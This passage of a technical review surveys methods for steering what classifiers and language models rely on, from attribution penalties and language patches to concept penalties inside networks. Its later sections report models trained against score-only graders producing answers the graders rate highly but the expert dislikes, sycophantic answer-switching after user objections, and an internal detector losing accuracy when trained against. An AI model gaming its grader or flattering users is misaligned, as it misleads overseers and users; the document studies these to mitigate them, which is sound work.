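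Purohit and colleagues also tried the method on a new set of tweets, where the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 and the occlusion penalty raised it to 69.1. These gains are unexplained and far larger than any in the original paper. The team did not report how those classifiers handled the newspaper articles, so the results are weak evidence about reliance on group names. Overall, the evidence that the penalty reduces false alarms is good for Gab and weak for Stormfront, where ordinary classifiers already made few such mistakes.

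### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making attribution penalties harder to satisfy without changing the model, and on better ways to test them.

#### Flat over a region, not at a point

As with the saturated feature described earlier, a gradient penalty can be zero at one particular input although the network still uses the feature. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere nearby:

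$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$ to the irrelevant features. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the researchers approximate it by trying random changes, searching for one that gives a high value, or calculating an upper bound.

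They report a network's accuracy on whichever predefined group of test examples it handles worst, which tests reliance better than average accuracy does. For example, a network that relies on patches should fail mainly on images where the patch is missing or misleading.

| Training | Digits with decoys | Skin lesions | Plants | Film reviews with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 0.1% |
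| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Largest gradient, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| Largest gradient, search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| Largest gradient, upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% | not tested |

On every dataset, at least one version of the new penalty beat the gradient penalty by a wide margin, though the best version varied. Some results were very unstable. The standard deviation was about 20 points for the gradient penalty on plants and on film reviews, and 12 points for the search version on film reviews.

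The skin-lesion column helps to interpret the lack of progress in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy averaged over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5% but raised it in the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0%, an improvement the average alone doesn't show. The version with random changes raised both accuracies, to 87.3% and 78.2%.

#### Penalising whole regions

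*Where Not to Learn* uses a penalty based on the network's output. During training, software divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction. If the most influential region lies outside the object that people outlined, one loss reduces its influence. Another loss penalises any later region outside the object that adds support for the prediction.

The paper includes two controls that most earlier work lacks. The researchers checked the networks with heat-map methods that played no part in training. For one network, ResNet-101, the share of images in which the heat-map's peak fell on the object rose from 40.3% to 46.0% by one method and from 37.9% to 48.9% by another. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the changes were negligible. They also gave the same outlines to networks trained without any attribution loss, simply by deleting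 or swapping the backgrounds of training images. Averaged over three networks, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Backgrounds deleted | Backgrounds swapped | Region penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench | 59.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-S | 75.9% | 74.9% | 77.5% |

On one dataset the penalty did no better than editing the images, and on the other it did better by about a point and a half. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the object is, which a developer can use without an explanation loss. The researchers write that overlap between the heat-maps and the outlines does not establish causal reliance.

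The researchers also applied the method to an AI agent that taps buttons on a phone screen, and its success rate was 89.2%, compared with 84.6% after standard training. These percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean the agent tapped correctly on three more tasks than after standard training and on one more than after training with a simple reward for success. With one training run per method, this is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

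*From Attribution to Action* (2025) aligns heat-maps with regions that a second component learns to select. A classifier trained on one photograph collection, LabelMe, reached 96.6% accuracy on another, Caltech101, compared with 91.9% for the best rival method. The researchers attribute this to features that stay valid across collections, but the result is also consistent with the regularisation effect that Shrestha and colleagues found.

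#### Rationales and demographic groups

In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) asked whether explanations of hate-speech decisions are equally plausible for posts about different groups. They scored agreement between integrated gradients and human rationales from 0 to 1, averaged the scores for each of eight groups, and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

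Their method adds two losses to RoBERTa. One trains an extra output to predict which words people marked. The other, an adversarial loss, discourages the network from encoding which group a post is about.

| Added losses | F1 | Agreement with rationales | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Rationale | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Adversarial | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
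| Both | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The rationale loss slightly improved agreement on a score that it does not directly adjust, which is mild evidence of a real change in the network. It did little for the gap between groups. The adversarial loss alone reduced that gap by more than a third, and both losses together reduced it by about half. The F1 figures need caution because the paper's main comparison gives plain RoBERTa an F1 of 0.691 instead of 0.724, an unexplained difference about twice the gain from both losses together. A smaller gap means only that the heat-maps match people's rationales more evenly across groups, not that the classifier makes equally few mistakes about each group, which is what FPRD is meant to measure.

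#### Testing with new shapes

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that a joint loss often fails because the task loss and the explanation loss can push the network's parameters in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel. Their method alternates between the two losses. After each ordinary training step, it adjusts only one added layer to make the network's internal representation of the full image resemble its representation of the highlighted part alone.

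Instead of heat-maps, they used new images that follow the same rule as the training images. For instance, they trained networks to tell cartoon foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. A network that had learned the intended rule should pass. In another test, networks learned whether triangles point up or down and then had to classify pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. These are average accuracies over 30 networks, with equal numbers of training images in each class:

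| Test | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and circles | 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| Triangles and circles | 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Pentagons | 50 | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Pentagons | 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The gradient penalty did worse than labels alone in all four rows, although it did slightly better in a few other settings. It had succeeded on digits with decoys, but that task only required it to stop the network from using one conspicuous square. In this task the network had to find the right feature, and marking everything outside a box as irrelevant does not achieve that. Tao and Shokri add that if developers already know about a spurious feature, removing it from the training data is simpler and more effective than penalising it.

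The alternating method's advantage shrank as data became plentiful and could disappear when one class was rare. With 1,000 images of foxes and cats in a ratio of one to nine, it reached 82.5%, compared with 83.4% for training on labels alone.

### Does any of this concern interactions?

None of these studies sets a target for how much one feature should change another's contribution. Their annotations are lists of words, highlighted words or outlined regions, and their penalties push the model to use or ignore them. Some methods affect interactions indirectly. The penalty by Ghitu and colleagues keeps the influence of each irrelevant feature small no matter how the other irrelevant features change, so it also suppresses interactions among them. In *Where Not to Learn*, the loss for later regions measures what a region adds once others are visible. This includes any interaction with them but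 does not separate it from the region's own effect. Tao and Shokri's triangle task depends on how the tip and the base are arranged, but the explanation is only a box around both.

The evidence that attribution penalties can change reliance therefore does not carry over automatically to REMOTE's interaction penalty, and there is a reason to expect more trouble with interactions. An occlusion attribution score compares the real sentence with one altered copy. An interaction score combines the real sentence with three altered copies, and the classification loss holds only the real sentence in place. Suppose an annotator wants "Sweden" and "failure" to interact more strongly in a post, and training changes the classifier's hate scores like this:

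| Version of the post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Sweden" masked | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "failure" masked | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both masked | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction score | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The interaction score has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 because the classifier now gives a higher hate score to a post with two blanks. Its prediction for the real post and both attribution scores there are unchanged. Since real posts don't contain blanks, the correction might have no effect outside training. It could also do harm if the classifier also gave higher hate scores to ordinary posts that resemble the one with both words missing.

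How often this happens has to be tested. A network uses the same parameters for masked and real text, so changing how it handles one will usually affect how it handles the other, and a few dozen varied rules may be hard to satisfy by changing its behavior on masked text alone. One test would be to replace "failure", "Sweden", or both with ordinary neutral words instead of blanks, which would give four natural posts including the original. If the interaction had really changed, the classifier's answers to these posts would also reflect the change.

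## How are such corrections given to larger models?

REMOTE needed a grammar and a set of penalties because its classifiers could not follow written corrections. BERT assigns a category to whatever text it receives, so adding the sentence "the name of a country is no evidence of hate" would only give it more text to classify. A large language model can translate explanations into rules, and it can also act on them directly if someone puts them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers.

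A prompt leaves the model's parameters as they were, so the correction works only while it is there and only if the model follows it. Researchers have tried several ways to make corrections more dependable:

| Route | What a person writes | What training changes | How researchers judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMOTE | A rule about phrases, with advice on scores | The classifier, through penalties on scores | F1 and bias on new text |
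| Language patches | "If condition, then consequence" | Added parts that learn once how to use patches | Whether answers change only where the patch applies |
| Reweighting | A phrase for the images a classifier gets wrong | The classifier's last layer | Accuracy on the worst group of images |
| Written feedback | A review of a whole answer | The model, sometimes through a learned grader | Accuracy, or an expert's score |
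| Concept penalties | Usually nothing | The model, or the layers that produce its answer | Accuracy on the worst group, or how often a behaviour occurs |

Of the newer routes, only concept penalties use attribution scores to correct the model.

### Patches written as conditions

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for developers to correct a classifier with a conditional sentence. One patch for restaurant reviews is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a report that the police found a bomb in the restaurant.

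The system adds two parts to the classifier. A gate estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition $c$ is true of the text $x$. An interpreter, $\mathcal{I}(x,q)$, classifies the text again with the consequence $q$ placed in front of it. The final answer mixes the interpreter's output with that of the original classifier, $f(x)$:

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\,\mathcal{I}(x,q) + \big[1-g(x,c)\big]\,f(x)$$

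Suppose the original classifier gives the sentence about tacos a 20% chance of being positive. If the gate is at 90% and the interpreter gives 95%, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. For the sentence about the police, a gate at 1% would barely change the original answer. Some patches, such as one that makes any two-star review negative, specify the answer themselves and need no interpreter. If a developer has written several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value.

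Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial reviews built from templates, such as "The food at the restaurant was wug". The invented word "wug" means good in one example and bad in another, depending on the patch, so the network has to read the patch to get the answer right. They also made sure that the patch alone did not reveal the answer. Without such invented words, accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70.6% to 55.6%. After this training, a developer can add, edit or delete patches without retraining the network.

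The clearest results come from restaurant reviews that praise the food but not the service, or the reverse. With patches that told the classifier which of the two should decide the verdict, it gave the requested answer 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% before. Where the condition was false, 99.4% of its answers stayed the same. On ordinary benchmarks the gains were smaller:

| Test | Original | Artificial training, no patches | Patches in the prompt | Patched |
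|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars (accuracy) | 93.1 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang (accuracy) | 89.1 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Clothing reviews (accuracy) | 89.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Married couples (F1) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The second column of figures is a control, showing that the extra training alone did not produce the gains. The third column is mostly of historical interest, because models have since become far better at following instructions. The network was T5-large, which had never learned to follow instructions of this kind, and an informal trial with GPT-3 ran into the same problem.

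The result for married couples came from seven patches, such as a rough rule that labels two people as married if they have a son. Six of the seven made the classifier worse than the original when used alone, because the gate too often applied a patch to sentences it did not fit. With all seven available, the gate often ranked the right patch highest. Even so, only 72.3% of the corrected mistakes involved a patch that really applied. In the rest, the classifier gave the right answer for a wrong reason, which the F1 score alone does not show.

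Matching the patches by fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples for the star reviews and for the married couples. For slang, 16 examples were enough, but fine-tuning made the classifier worse at sentences that use the same words literally, all of which the patched classifier got right.

The patch about "bomb" describes an interaction, since the word should count as praise only when it describes food. But nobody has to measure how the network combines the words, because the patch acts on the network's answer. The fault therefore stays in the original classifier and returns if someone deletes the patch. The system also can't combine patches, such as one stating that caviar is a food and another about how people describe food. Murty and colleagues expect it to handle new kinds of patches poorly, such as ones that require counting. Their templates are much looser than REMOTE's list of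 predicates, but someone still has to anticipate what people will want to say.

### Describing mistakes instead of causes

Clarify, a tool for correcting image classifiers, requires less of its users. It first appeared in *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* (2023), and Lee, Lam and colleagues described it in full in *Clarify* (2024). The user sees correctly classified and misclassified images from one category side by side, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". There is no heat-map, and the user doesn't have to say what the classifier should have relied on.

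CLIP then scores how well each training image in that category matches the phrase. Images above a threshold form one group, $D_{>}$, and the rest form another, $D_{\le}$. Clarify retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise whichever group's loss is larger:

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\le})\big)$$

If the average loss is 0.2 for water birds photographed over water and 0.9 for water birds photographed over land, only the 0.9 counts until training brings it down. A classifier that recognises water birds by the water can't do well on both groups.

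Twenty-six people without special expertise tried Clarify on two collections, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each. In one collection, the classifier tends to confuse the type of bird with the background. In the other, it has to recognise blond hair and relies partly on gender. "Worst" is the accuracy on whichever combination, such as water birds on land, the classifier handles worst:

| Training | Birds: worst | Birds: average | Hair: worst | Hair: average |
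|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels only | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Category labels, balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Background or gender labelled in every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Using a short phrase, the best participants did about as well as a standard method that needs an extra label for every image. The typical participant's correction for birds was less effective, raising the worst accuracy by 6 points but lowering the average by 12.

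The 2023 abstract gives the average improvement in worst-group accuracy as 7.3%, and the 2024 paper gives it as 17.1%. The gain depends heavily on the comparison. It was 6.4 points for birds and 17.9 for hair against whichever label-only method in the table did better. These figures are also somewhat generous, because they use each participant's best phrase, judged by the worst-group accuracy it produced. A real user would have to choose a phrase with the help of a score in the interface, which estimates how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct answers.

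The researchers themselves used Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 kinds of consistent mistake. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining with written descriptions of these mistakes and no new images raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. An automatic method for suggesting keywords did worse. It often proposed words that just described the category, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with its keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the groups it had found.

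Comparing right and wrong predictions seems easier than interpreting a heat-map, and heat-maps did little to reveal unknown faults when Adebayo and colleagues studied them. But the comparison works only if some of the available images expose the fault. If every water bird in a collection has water behind it, the classifier makes no mistakes that a user could describe. A phrase such as "water background" also doesn't specify how two features should interact.

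### Training on written feedback

A model that writes whole paragraphs can make mistakes that no label describes, so people often comment on the answer as a whole. In an early experiment with Llama 2, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) collected comments on 1,565 answers to general-knowledge questions and 796 judgements about whether a sentence on sport is plausible (*Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*). Over almost a month, ten annotators corrected each answer and its reasoning, ticked the types of error, and described what was wrong. One annotator pointed out that the second step of an argument treated the actor Robin Williams as still alive.

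Fine-tuning on all this feedback raised accuracy on the sports questions from 59.7% to 74.7% but made almost no difference on the general-knowledge questions (60.4% and 60.8%). The descriptions of errors don't seem to have helped, so most of the improvement probably came from the corrected answers. When the researchers left out the descriptions, accuracy changed from 61.6% to 61.1% on general knowledge and from 75.5% to 79.5% on sport. Each test had only about 200 questions, so the difference on sport is about eight questions.

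The descriptions may have been wasted because Joshi and colleagues treated writing them as a separate task, and nothing forced the model to use that skill when answering a question. More recent methods link the two tasks more closely. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model directly on comments, without first converting them to scores, so it learns which responses go with which feedback.

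Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, still train the model on numerical scores but use written reviews to produce them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores, can require around 100,000 scored answers, far more than an expert could review. Ye and Benton therefore train a grader to imitate a smaller number of the expert's reviews, including the reasoning before the score. The grader then scores the model's answers during training. As the model's answers change, the expert reviews some of the new ones, and the grader learns from those reviews.

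The method was tested on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Results were compared with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. For stories, the method achieved all of that improvement with a third of the reviews, or about 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. For experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with a tenth of the reviews. Putting guidance in the grader's prompt instead of fine-tuning the grader achieved at most about 35% of the improvement, and for the plans it was no better than a basic prompt.

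Graders trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reviews, were much easier to exploit. Models trained against them soon produced answers that the graders scored highly but the expert disliked. This result probably differs from that of the Llama 2 experiment because the grader here has to reproduce a review before it gives a score, so the review can influence the score.

In both tasks, however, the "expert" was a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5), and the same model judged the results. The experiments therefore show that written reviews can pass on a strong model's judgement efficiently. Human reviewers might be less consistent or write less. The method also measures only how good the answers are. A reviewer could object that a story's ending depends on a cliché, but the training does not check what the model relied on when it wrote the next one.

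### Penalising reliance on a concept

Researchers still use attribution scores, but increasingly apply them to the inside of a network instead of its input. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no written explanation. A person supplies an image that misleads the network and a copy without the misleading feature, and a single such pair can be enough. The method uses integrated gradients along the path from one image to the other to find the layer that contributes most to the error, then makes a small edit to that layer's weights.

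*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire released in 2026, instead uses attribution scores as a penalty, as REMOTE does. The thing they penalise is a concept inside the network. At any layer, a network represents an input as a long list of numbers, called its activation, $z$. Averaging the activations for pictures with a water background, and subtracting the average for pictures with a land background, gives a direction $v$. This is the direction in which the activation moves when the background changes from land to water. The remaining layers turn the activation into a score, $s(z)$, and training minimises

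$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\nu(z,v)$ is the concept's attribution score. In the simplest version, $\nu$ is the gradient of $s$ along $v$, which measures how much the score would change if the activation moved slightly in the direction of "water". Another version, gradient-times-input, multiplies that gradient by the amount of the concept in the activation. Both versions apply REMOTE's squared penalty, with a target of 0, to a concept instead of a word.

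The penalty is meant to stop the network from relying on a concept, even if the activation still contains it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 4 for "webbed feet" and 2 for "water background", and the score is the first number plus three times the second, or 10. The gradient for the background is 3, so the penalty is 9λ. If training changes the weight on the background from 3 to 0, the score becomes 4 and the penalty disappears. The activation still contains the 2, so one can still tell from it that the picture shows water. Fel and colleagues give the example of a program for screening job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Sometimes a model even needs an unwelcome concept, because it has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request.

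#### Birds that always match their background

They tested the penalty in a case where Clarify's users would have had nothing to describe. All 2,066 training images showed land birds on land or water birds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test used 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. With ordinary training, DINOv2, a large image network, was 51.6% accurate on its worst group. Applying the penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of $\nu$, and applying them at an earlier layer raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%.

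The missing information came from 128 extra images that showed 64 birds on both backgrounds. The researchers calculated the direction $v$ from these images without using the birds' categories, so the images took less work to prepare than new training examples. Still, someone had to suspect that the model relied on the background and be able to vary it independently of the bird. A developer who can do that might simply add the pictures, with labels, to the training data.

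The choice of direction also mattered more than the penalty. With DINOv2's own parameters frozen, using the difference between averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a direction fitted to detect the background as accurately as possible. The best detector tends to give little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, but the classifier may use those directions.

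### Rules about when a concept may count

A penalty on "water background" applies to every image. Fel and colleagues also multiply the penalty by a condition, so that it applies only in a certain context:

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathbb{1}(z_k > 0)\;\nu(z, v_k)^2\Big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(z_k>0)$ is 1 if the network detects context $k$ in the image and 0 otherwise, and $v_k$ is the direction of the concept to ignore in that context. The contexts and concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into a limited set of features (here 300, with about 16 active at a time).

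One rule for recognising a breed of spaniel was to rely on the tongue if it was visible and otherwise on the ears. The formula can only specify what to ignore, so the first half of the rule has to be written as "ignore the ears while the tongue is visible". Heat-maps showed the classifier's attention moving from the tongue to the ears as the rule required.

For golf balls, the researchers checked the rules by hiding parts of the image. One rule was to rely on the tee if there is one and otherwise on the ball. Another did the same with a watermark. This table shows how much the score for "golf ball" fell when they hid each part, in images that contained the tee or watermark:

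| Hidden part | "Tee, otherwise ball" | "Watermark, otherwise ball" | Trained to rely on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tee or watermark | 27% | 33% | no drop |
| Ball | 7% | 6% | about 50% |

In images without a tee or watermark, the classifiers with conditional rules behaved like the one trained to rely on the ball. Nobody would want a classifier to identify golf balls by a watermark, but the rules show how precisely a developer can control what the last part of a network relies on. They do not show that this improves accuracy. The experiments covered a few categories and kept DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, frozen.

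#### How close this comes to an interaction constraint

REMOTE's interaction score is one feature's contribution when another is present minus its contribution when the other is absent. A conditional rule sets a target for one of these contributions. If the ball contributes 0 when there is a tee and 0.5 when there isn't, the interaction score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the network has learned an interaction even though the penalty doesn't include an interaction score. Among current methods, conditional rules are the closest counterpart to REMOTE's interaction penalty because they specify when a concept may contribute.

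It also avoids the conflict between the attribution and interaction targets in the "Sweden" example. A conditional rule could be "ignore the name of a country unless an insult describes it". This would penalise reliance on "Sweden" only in posts without such an insult, so the classifier could still use the combination of country and insult in other posts. The approach also needs no blanked-out sentences, which were a weak point of REMOTE's interaction score.

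The match is imperfect because REMOTE compares altered versions of one sentence, whereas a conditional rule compares different real images. If golf balls on tees usually appear in close-up, the close-up might cause the classifier to switch from ball to tee. The formula also can't be used to make a combination count *more*, as the annotator wanted for "Sweden" and "failure". Hiding the tee, the ball, and then both in the same image would give an actual interaction score. Comparing that score before and after training would show how much the rule had changed it.

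### A fault that no single example shows

REMOTE's annotators needed a sentence in which something looked wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that can arise without any such example. The researchers asked language models multiple-choice questions and then objected to correct answers with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They measured the sycophantic agreement rate, the percentage of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, on 1,000 questions with 11 different objections.

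For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. In about half of the training examples, a large model had written all the preferred replies and a small model all the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these examples alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preferred and rejected replies were swapped. Only 4% of all the training examples had more than one turn of conversation, and the few in which a user corrected a fact did not reward giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

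People therefore could not highlight a phrase or correct an individual reply, but they could still describe the behaviour and find its direction inside the model. For one run, Fel and colleagues took 4,706 conversations in which OLMo-3-7B had first answered correctly. The model changed its answer after the objection in 2,217 of them and kept it in the rest. The direction $v$ was the difference between the two groups' average activations. During preference training, they penalised how much the model's preference for one reply over the other depended on $v$.

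With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept the improvements in mathematics and general reasoning from that training. Removing examples, changing the rewards and adding special prompts did no better than training more gently, and gentler training reduces both the sycophancy and the improvements. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because preference training raised its sycophancy less and the uncertainty is large compared with that increase.

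The conclusion is limited because only the gradient-times-input version of the penalty worked well. Other versions that had succeeded on birds, such as one that swapped in another example's value for the concept, did not. The conversations used to find the direction and those used to test the model also had the same format, a quiz question followed by an objection, so the result doesn't show how the penalty would affect flattery or agreement about matters of opinion.

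Training against an internal measurement can make that measurement less reliable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original detector's score for recognising replies that give in fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect, while a refitted detector still scored 1.

### Who or what supplied the specification

None of these concept penalties began with an annotator reading a model's answer and writing down what was wrong with it:

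| Experiment | Who chose the concept | What located it in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | The researchers | 64 birds, each shown on two backgrounds |
| Spaniels and golf balls | The researchers, as a rule in words | Features from a sparse autoencoder |
| Sycophancy | The researchers | The model's own replies, sorted by whether it gave in |
| Chest X-rays | A language model, following written instructions | Features that the language model selected |

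The X-ray experiment comes closest to using a written explanation. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung, but every patient with the condition in the training images also had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Fel and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 pictures of what each of 120 autoencoder features responds to. They explained what counts as evidence of a collapsed lung and asked how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue. Even with a version of the instructions that didn't mention drains, the model picked out features for tubes, as well as for electrode leads, printed text and image edges.

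Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy on the worst group of patients. Training on balanced data gave 56.0%, and several of the penalties based on the language model's choices matched or beat that. The test had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and 56% accuracy is poor for a yes-or-no question. The experiment is better evidence that a language model can identify suspicious features from general instructions than that the resulting classifier is useful.

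Clarify suggests a way to get the direction $v$ from a user's own words. CLIP could split images into two groups by how well they match a phrase such as "water background", and $v$ would be the difference between the groups' average activations. The images would have to come from outside the confounded training set. If every picture with water also shows a water bird, $v$ would mix the bird with the background, and the penalty would discourage the network from relying on either.
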